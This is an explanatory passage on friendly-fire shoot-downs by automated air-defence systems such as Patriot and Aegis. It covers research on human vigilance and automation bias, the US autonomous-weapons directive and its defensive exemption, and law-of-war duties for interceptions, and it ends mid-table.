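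The ship's crew had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night, sooner than expected, after US strikes on Yemen. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several sources of information failed or were weak at the same time:

- IFF had repeatedly malfunctioned during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
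- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out several times in the preceding hours and days.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

Each of these should have helped make up for the failure of another. Air Force Times reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". An unknown object approaching the ships soon after a missile attack could easily look like another missile.

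The investigation treated the launch as the captain's decision, so a person apparently approved it, even though Aegis can fire without approval. It concluded that his "decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to him, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Some of the causes were outside his control.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that sailors on watch across the group of ships had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. At 11:25 p.m. universal time, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

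For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer supervising the watch for the group gave no order to break off or cease fire. The cruiser *Gettysburg* had launched both missiles by 11:26, so only a very fast order could have prevented the second launch. The investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped it. The delay could have mattered more for a third F/A-18, which the cruiser was tracking but did not fire at.

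The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the whole group's air defence but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, so the crew had little practice working with the other ships. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises human causes (too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion) and leaves out the equipment. This makes the event look more like a simple failure of judgement than the longer accounts of the investigation do.

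The Navy has since addressed both. Officials told TWZ that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. They had also found that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, so other crews could have been missing the same information. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the published investigation does not state whether the Navy dismissed him.

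### The F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six people on board ejected and survived. US Central Command attributed the mistaken shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles fired from the ground.

Within a day, suspicion had moved to a piloted aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles.

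*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that US Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. No final investigation appears to be public, so the account of the Kuwaiti pilot still rests on anonymous sources. If that account is right, the losses show that a person in direct control of a weapon can make the same kind of mistake several times in a row, but they are not evidence about automated air defence.

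Another US jet was lost in a similar way on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is not finished.

### Comparing the cases

The table separates four kinds of failure. A failure of mode awareness means someone did not know what the system would do in its current firing mode. A dash means the public accounts report no failure of that kind.

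| Case | Settings | Mode awareness | Identification | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad | – | No IFF reply; codes missing | Crew fired without waiting for more information |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode left on, with launchers on standby | Director did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" | False missile track | Order given without checking the mode |
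| Iran Air 655, 1988 | – | – | Airliner taken for a fighter | Crew reported a climb as a descent |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar misaligned, by Iran's account | – | Airliner taken for a threat | Operator fired without permission |
| F/A-18, 2024 | – | – | IFF and data link faulty; jets labelled "unknown" | Captain fired; others did not stop him |
| F-15Es, 2026 | – | – | US jets taken for enemy aircraft | Pilot reportedly fired three times |

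Only one of these six cases clearly involved a launch that nobody had consciously authorised. This does not show that approving each shot is more dangerous than system-level supervision. Crews may approve most shots at aircraft and use automatic firing mainly against missiles. Most mistakes involving aircraft would then occur under approval, even if approval were safer. A fair comparison would need the number of correct and mistaken shots in each mode, against similar targets and with similar numbers of friendly aircraft nearby.

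The numbers are also too small to give a reliable error rate. Even if the Patriot engagements in 2003 were independent of one another, two errors in 11 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent for the long-run rate. Near misses would add to the evidence, but they rarely become public. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War while systems were in automatic mode, which suggests that a list of shoot-downs understates how often that mode went wrong.

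Human approval does not reliably prevent a mistaken shoot-down, even when the crew has a minute or more to decide. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, and the crew of the *Vincennes* had about four. Lack of time made both decisions harder, but neither crew faced the five-second limit that Iron Dome's crews describe. Better information, or a clearer view of the information they already had, would have helped them most.

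The 2003 F/A-18 case shows a danger specific to automatic modes, where an order can fire a weapon even though the person giving it intends something else. We cannot tell from one case how often this would happen with better displays or stricter procedures.

Mistaken shoot-downs are also only one of the two ways air defence can fail; the other is failing to stop a real attack. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding attributes this to a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had given it low priority, because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. The Scud killed more than nine times as many people as Patriot's two mistaken shots in 2003, so a change that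 prevented mistaken shots could still lead to more deaths overall if it made the system miss even a few real missiles.

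## How well do people supervise automated weapons?

People are generally poor at watching a reliable machine for rare mistakes. Their attention drifts during long, quiet watches, and each correct result makes the next one easier to accept. Skills fade when the machine does the work, and a person who suddenly has to step in needs time to work out what is happening. Training and experience seem to reduce these problems without removing them. The severity of these problems among air-defence crews is less certain, because the experiments tested students, volunteers and people in other jobs.

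### Long, quiet watches

During the Second World War, British aircrew used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they missed more submarines as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job in which participants watched a hand move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep fall in detections during the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then a slower decline. The National Academies put the early fall at about 10 percent. In a later experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated automated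 radar display, closer to a modern console, for two hours. They took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

People who report fewer signals may still be seeing them just as well. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and separate two possible causes. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity), or they may want stronger evidence before they report one (a shift in criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

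d′ = z(share of real signals reported) − z(share of harmless events reported)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose an observer at first reports 84 percent of real signals and 16 percent of harmless events, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the observer reports 69 percent and 7 percent, and d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2. The observer now misses about twice as many signals, but only because they have become more reluctant to report them.

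Experiments often find this shift in criterion, but researchers still dispute how often sensitivity falls. For the supervisor of an automatic weapon, the "signal" is a mistake by the system. A supervisor who has watched hundreds of correct identifications has good reason to expect another. They may want strong evidence of a mistake before stopping an engagement, but in automatic mode the weapon fires while they wait for it.

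In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits, even allowing for how long they had been at the task. Air-defence crews may wait for hours, but 12 people are too small a sample to estimate how the effect would grow over such long waits.

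Fatigue can also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in searching sonar images for threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four search sessions. In three of these, software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Accuracy with the software held steady overnight, but the participants' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The study cannot show that the software kept their accuracy up, because everyone did the unaided session while still alert.

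Attention does not always decline over time. The National Academies describe experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which people's performance hardly fell over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance began to fall almost at once. A screen full of air traffic may therefore keep a crew more alert than Mackworth's dial did, though an empty screen is probably much like the dial.

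### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that demonstrated it clearly. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

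| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right.

A single correct result may be enough to make people relax. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task between the two. These numbers are small, and the agents were not weapons. But participants who missed a defect were often very confident, which would be dangerous in a supervisor who checks only when in doubt.

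*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias on a military task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

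In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. For trials where the advice was wrong, the study's adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores but not for other differences, such as how hard each group tried.

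The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). It would then include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

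The West Point exercise resembles engagement approval more than system-level supervision, because the cadets had to answer every time. It did not test whether people fail to act when nothing prompts them, which is the main danger when someone supervises a system in automatic mode. The cadets will become Army officers, but they were not trained air-defence operators, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

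*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments designed to make the stakes feel more real. Participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies in a simulation, and a robot then gave them random feedback, which reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. Air-defence crews may not share this caution, because they may die if they wrongly hold fire.

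There is some evidence that professionals do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their own job found weaker bias or none. The radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms, are an exception. Air-defence crews have a much stronger reason to be careful than online workers, but they have less time to check than radiologists do.

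### Fading skills and sudden handovers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their ability to do it declines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites the paper as one of the works that explain why human overseers often miss a machine's errors. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same trade-off with the "lumberjack analogy", the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at noticing and handling failures.

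The Patriot crews' loss of aircraft-tracking skills before 2003 fits this pattern. Simulators can restore some skill, but Hawley doubts that they can fully replace experience, because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene are the hardest to simulate.

Even a skilled operator needs to know which aircraft are currently where, what the system is doing and why. Someone who has been controlling the system by hand already knows this, but a supervisor may have to work it out after something goes wrong. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, writing about Patriot, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the minute of panic as the crew rushing to work out what is happening.

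The crash of Air France flight 447 followed a failed handover from autopilot to crew. In June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. According to Breaking Defense, the surprised crew could not work out what had happened, and one pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues add that a flood of alerts made the stall harder to recognise, so lack of practice was only part of the problem. Scharre told Breaking Defense that a person who is present but inattentive provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

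### A warning from 1992

Hawley was an air-defence officer before he became a psychologist, and he worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what research into automation implied for air defence. He had concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He raised this with the people developing the system and its training, but they did not take his advice. The Army then staffed its crews with less experienced people and shortened their training.

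After the 2003 shoot-downs, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew that doesn't know when the computer is likely to be wrong has little basis for stopping it. If they therefore accept everything it does, they have no effect on what the weapon hits. He reports that US officials have accepted little more than having someone at the console as meeting a requirement for "positive human control".

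He goes further and writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He is no longer sure what training would be adequate. If he is right, better training would reduce mistakes but could never make the supervisor a dependable safeguard. He still accepts automatic modes but wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it.

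This is the view of one unusually well-informed practitioner. He gave his warning 11 years before the shoot-downs, and the experiments on attention and trust broadly support it. But his report is mostly a personal account of one weapon, whose automatic mode gave crews few ways to intervene. He also acknowledges that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when. Crews of almost any system are likely to trust it too much at some point, so the fact that his warning came true does not show how often supervision fails.

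### Patriot and Aegis: training or circumstances?

In a Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation's rules and training can encourage or restrain automation bias. Their main evidence is the contrast between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have similar automatic functions.

Critics of the Army's training said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. From this training, the official preference for automatic mode and the memory of success in 1991, crews learned to react quickly, fire early and not question the system. According to the study, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Excessive trust can therefore lead people to approve mistaken engagements as well as fail to stop automatic ones.

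On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify each aircraft or missile, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The 1991 Navy manual that contains the warning about faulty IFF also describes their training as never-ending.

These differences could well affect how much crews trust their systems, but the two services also had different jobs. In 2003 Patriot crews were working underneath thousands of friendly flights while waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond. A destroyer captain who expects one or two missiles can keep the automatic mode off. A warship also has room for ten or more people on watch, far more than can fit in a Patriot control station.

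The equipment also differed, in that only Aegis crews could write their own rules for the automatic mode. Better training might have made Patriot crews more suspicious of the system's false missile tracks, but it would not have prevented those tracks.

The Army at first forbade Patriot's automatic mode and later made it the default, which shows that an organisation can change how crews use the same basic weapon. But Patriot had taken on missile defence in between, so its equipment and mission had changed along with the instructions.

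Aegis's record does not clearly show that the Navy's approach is much safer. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, and the *Gettysburg* shot down a US jet in December 2024, a month after the Georgetown study appeared. There is no public count of Aegis engagements, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. The study also relies partly on manuals, which don't show whether crews followed their instructions.

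The crew of the *Vincennes* may even have trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. However, one reconstruction suggests that the crew received data about another aircraft because the system had reused a track number. If so, they were not rejecting correct information.

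Training and organisation probably help explain why Patriot crews accepted false identifications so readily. Mission and equipment better explain why the identifications were false and why the crews had so little other information. A stronger test would compare crews with different training on the same console and simulated attack. The Army's trials come closest to this. Hawley still saw mistakes in those trials, which suggests that the Army's modest changes to training after 2003 were not enough.

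### What might help?

Short breaks and feedback have the most direct experimental support as ways to sustain attention. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or telling people how they were doing, could reduce or prevent the decline in attention, whereas urging them to concentrate had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, but they caution that laboratory tasks often differ from real watches. Still, a crew on a three-and-a-half-hour shift, like Iron Dome's, could take turns at the screen with little disruption.

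Feedback is harder to give, because a quiet watch produces no results to report. A unit could insert artificial tracks, including some that the computer misidentifies, and tell operators how many they caught. It would have to make sure that the launchers could not fire at the artificial tracks, and that nobody mistook a real attack for a test.

Such exercises would also provide the "tough cases" that Hawley wants in training. Indirect evidence suggests that these cases would help. In experiments that the National Academies describe, people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than others, even after signals became rare. If the same holds for mistakes by a weapon system, crews should practise with far more mistakes than they will meet in service. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the extra caution after seeing a failure may fade quickly, so one course before deployment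 might not be enough.

Crews would see more unusual cases if they stayed in post longer. Hawley says that routine Army personnel moves take Patriot operators away before they become fully proficient. The radiologists' results also suggest that experience helps, since the very experienced were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to resist a wrong suggestion. But officers can serve for years without learning how the system fails, and senior officers commanded both the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*.

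A display could also show how certain the computer is, instead of just labelling a track "hostile". West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they were told that their adviser had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 percent when they were told that the testing and training were still under way. They were evidently willing to use information about reliability. But these descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that a misleading confidence label could do harm.

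In a drone simulation cited by Smith and colleagues, operators responded less well to alerts when many were false. A confidence score might not have helped in 2003, because the computer may have rated the false missile as very likely to be real. A review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output independently. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

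A second check works only if it is reasonably independent of the first. Suppose two operators each miss half of the system's mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same mistake only a quarter of the time. If both look at the same false track and expect the same attack, they may still miss nearly half. The Iron Dome technician, whose data differed slightly from the commander's, could add much more than a second officer who only repeats what is on the first officer's screen.

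Responses to alertness checks can also become automatic. Some trains require drivers to press a pedal or answer a signal at intervals to prove that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to do this correctly even when they are no longer properly aware of their surroundings. A button that only confirms that an air-defence supervisor is present could fail in the same way.

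Cameras and sensors might detect a loss of attention more directly. In the autopilot experiment, Ficarella and colleagues predicted reaction times from eye movements better than chance, but not nearly well enough for a reliable alarm. *Looks Fine to Me* found that physiological signals varied so much between people that any such system might have to be fitted to each user.

The broadest remedy is to run air-defence units like "high-reliability organisations", which are groups such as air traffic controllers and nuclear submarine crews that do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their members watch for small signs of trouble and try to correct errors before they grow. Hawley recommends these habits but says that Patriot units have not achieved them and that they are hard to sustain. The evidence comes mainly from studies of organisations that already do well, so it is hard to tell which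 habits cause their success or whether another unit could copy them. In 2024 an aircraft carrier's escort shot down one of the carrier's jets, even though carrier flight decks are a standard example of a high-reliability organisation.

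## What do national rules, the law of war and the UN talks require?

Neither US policy nor the law of war requires a person to approve each interception. US policy also exempts many human-supervised defensive systems from the high-level review that other autonomous weapons need. The law of war requires armed forces to take care not to harm civilians, and with a fast weapon they have to do much of this before an attack begins. UN talks may eventually add rules for these systems, but in November 2026 governments agreed only to spend two more years working on a text that might not be binding.

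### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The computer may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot.
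- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A specific group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and a model of aircraft is too general to count. An operator who approves a batch of five rockets on the screen has therefore selected the targets. An Aegis captain who activates doctrine against anything that behaves like a cruise missile has chosen only a type of target and left the selection to the computer.

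A weapon that can fire with or without its crew's approval counts as autonomous, even if the crew nearly always approve each shot. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding an approval step that crews can switch off.

The definition of operator supervision sets no minimum time for the operator to react. A gun that allows its operator three seconds to stop it could qualify, as could one that allows several minutes. A weapon that meets the definition has a way for the operator to stop it, but the operator may not have enough time to use it.

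The directive requires weapons of every category to be designed so that both commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. Without a definition, reviewers have no minimum standard for judging a design. Since the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a captain who approves Aegis doctrine in advance may supply the required judgement even if nobody considers the individual shot.

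Some other requirements are more concrete. For example, the controls must make clear which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The equivalent passage in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required only that trained operators could readily understand the controls. The newer wording could help prevent mistakes like that of the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in April 2003 without realising that one would fire.

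### The exemption for defensive systems

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The officials include the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A defensive system does not need this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is operator-supervised;
- it selects and engages materiel targets, meaning objects and not people;
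- its purpose is local defence against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks;
- it protects an installation with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis fit these conditions when they defend a ship or base against missiles. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the systems still need realistic tests, trained operators and a legal review. Officials must also document why each one qualifies. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon for another purpose needs senior approval first.

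The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, not on how its software works. If engineers added a machine-learning classifier to Patriot, the new version would need testing and legal review, but it would not need senior review if it stayed within the conditions above. This makes upgrades faster, but the most senior officials might never examine a change that makes the system's behaviour harder to predict.

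The phrase "materiel targets" leaves open whether the exemption covers automatic fire at crewed aircraft as well as at rockets and drones. It seems to, because an aircraft is an object even with a pilot inside. A needless shot at a rocket wastes an interceptor, but Patriot's two mistaken shots at aircraft in 2003 killed three airmen. A narrower exemption could have covered only uncrewed targets, although a crewed bomber attacking a ship at low level can leave as little time to respond as a missile.

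### What changed in 2023

The 2012 directive already had an exemption for defensive systems. The 2023 version widened it in two ways.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Defending installations with people | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Defending crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
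| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not included | Included |

Adding networked defence allows one ship's missiles to protect another ship, or a launcher outside a base to protect the people inside. This suits modern air defence, in which separate radars and launchers share tracks. It also means the supervisor may be far from the people at risk and depend on data from someone else's radar.

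Extending the exemption to uncrewed vehicles changes its justification. The usual argument for automatic fire is that people will die if the defence waits for approval, but if a drone boat sinks, its owner loses money and perhaps a mission. The wording for uncrewed vehicles also omits the conditions about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it would let a system defend a drone boat automatically against one slow attacker, even when a person had several minutes to decide, though the drafters may not have intended this.

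Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Both descriptions fit the directive as a whole, which kept the same basic standard and review process, but the wider exemption is a real change for air defence.

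The 2023 version also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

### The review ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Among other things, the memorandum directed the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to how the United States treats defensive systems.

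Official statements give little idea of what a new version of the directive might contain. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 directive, which explicitly allows weapons that fire without further input from an operator. The official's statement is accurate only if switching a system on counts as being in the loop.

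The Pentagon has also revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the new version, approved in April 2026 but not published, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the official presumably did not count its older, rule-based computer as AI. The new guidance covers targeting in general and does not replace the directive.

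In November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued guidance on weapons that stop drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says it aims to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding these weapons. That kind of approval determines how soon a unit receives a weapon, and nothing in Vincent's description suggests that the guidance changes who may fire it.

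Britain said in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, which sounds stricter than the US rule. Russia considers human control important but thinks each state should choose its own methods. Türkiye has said that control need not be constant or direct in every phase of a weapon's use. Either the Russian or the Turkish position would allow a crew to leave an air-defence system in automatic mode.

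### Applying the law of war to an interception

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces may attack. Its main modern rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but many of its basic rules bind them as customary law. The treaty's definition of "attacks" covers defensive as well as offensive acts of violence. Most interceptions therefore seem to count as attacks, although a lawyer could argue that destroying an empty rocket is not violence against anyone.

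The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. An incoming rocket or missile is clearly a military objective, so a simple check of speed and course may be enough for a gun that rarely faces anything else. An enemy bomber is also a lawful target, even though the attack will probably kill its crew. An airliner is not a lawful target, but it can look much like a military aircraft on radar.

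An honest mistake does not automatically break the rule of distinction. Lawyers ask what the people responsible knew, what they could have found out, and whether a reasonable person in their position would have fired. For Iran Air flight 655, how the warship's crew handled the altitude data therefore matters at least as much as the fact that they hit an airliner.

The rule of distinction gives little protection to friendly aircrew, because it exists mainly to protect civilians. The Patriot crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 killed allied and American airmen without attacking any civilians, so any legal consequences would come from national military law. A legal review limited to the law of war could therefore approve a weapon that was dangerous to its own side. The US directive covers this gap because its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes any target that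 commanders or operators did not intend to hit.

#### Precautions

Armed forces must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so what the law requires depends partly on the time available. A crew with seconds to stop a mortar round can do little more than trust the system's settings, but a crew with four minutes before an unidentified aircraft arrives can try another radio call or ask a headquarters that has more information.

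A system in automatic mode may fire at a slow aircraft as soon as it has a track, before anyone can take a precaution that would otherwise be feasible. A commander would find it easier to defend automatic fire at fast missiles than at everything in the same zone.

Many of the best precautions are taken before an attack, such as loading civilian flight paths into the system, testing IFF equipment and closing airspace. Iran was expecting retaliation but had not closed its airspace to airliners when one of its units shot down flight 752. Grounding civilian flights for a few hours would probably have saved everyone on board, whichever firing mode the unit was using.

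The duty to cancel applies to supervisors too. If a supervisor sees that the target is an airliner and can still abort the interceptor, the law requires them to do so. If the interceptor cannot accept commands after launch, the supervisor can comply only before launch.

#### Proportionality and falling debris

An interception can kill people below, because the rocket, the interceptor or parts of both fall to the ground. Interceptors that miss can fall too. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

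The rule is hard to apply to interceptions. Its drafters were mainly thinking of attacks on enemy territory, whereas debris from an interception often falls on the defender's own civilians. The treaty protects civilians without mentioning nationality, but lawyers disagree about how far the rule governs harm to a state's own population. Destroying an enemy weapon is probably a "military" advantage, but saving civilians from a rocket is less clearly one. Whatever the law requires, a state defending its own towns has strong reasons to limit debris.

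As an invented example, suppose a rocket that hits a certain neighbourhood kills one person on average, and debris from intercepting it overhead kills 0.01. If the rocket has a 5 percent chance of landing there, firing saves an average of 0.05 lives and the debris kills 0.01 people. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, firing saves 0.005 lives but the debris still kills 0.01 people, so firing does more harm than good. The lives saved and lost are equal when the chance is 1 percent.

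The legal test involves more than this calculation, but a commander who sets the firing threshold needs to know roughly where that point is. In automatic mode, the same judgement then applies to every later rocket. Defenders can also reduce the danger each interception poses to people on the ground by intercepting rockets away from houses, as Iron Dome's computer is designed to do.

#### Legal review of the weapon

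States that have joined the 1977 treaty must review each new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but requires similar reviews under its own policy. A defensive system should usually pass, because a commander can set it to fire at missiles and keep it away from civilian aircraft.

The hard part is deciding what to review, because that depends on whether a person approves each shot. Block's study of Iron Dome, a legal review of this kind from outside the military, is inconsistent on this point. If a person approves each interception, the review should concentrate on what that person can see and how long they have, but if the system fires unless somebody stops it, the review should concentrate on the settings and how well the computer follows them.

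Settings can also change after the review. An Aegis captain can have new doctrine written before each deployment, and the original reviewers cannot have examined every combination of settings. Reviewers can approve limits on the settings crews may choose, but somebody then has to check the chosen settings, preferably with legal advice.

### Who is responsible when nobody approved the shot?

A computer cannot be legally responsible for a mistaken shot. If nobody approved the shot, lawyers have to look at the earlier decisions that made it possible and at whether anyone had a fair chance to stop it.

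| Who | What they decide | Possible fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
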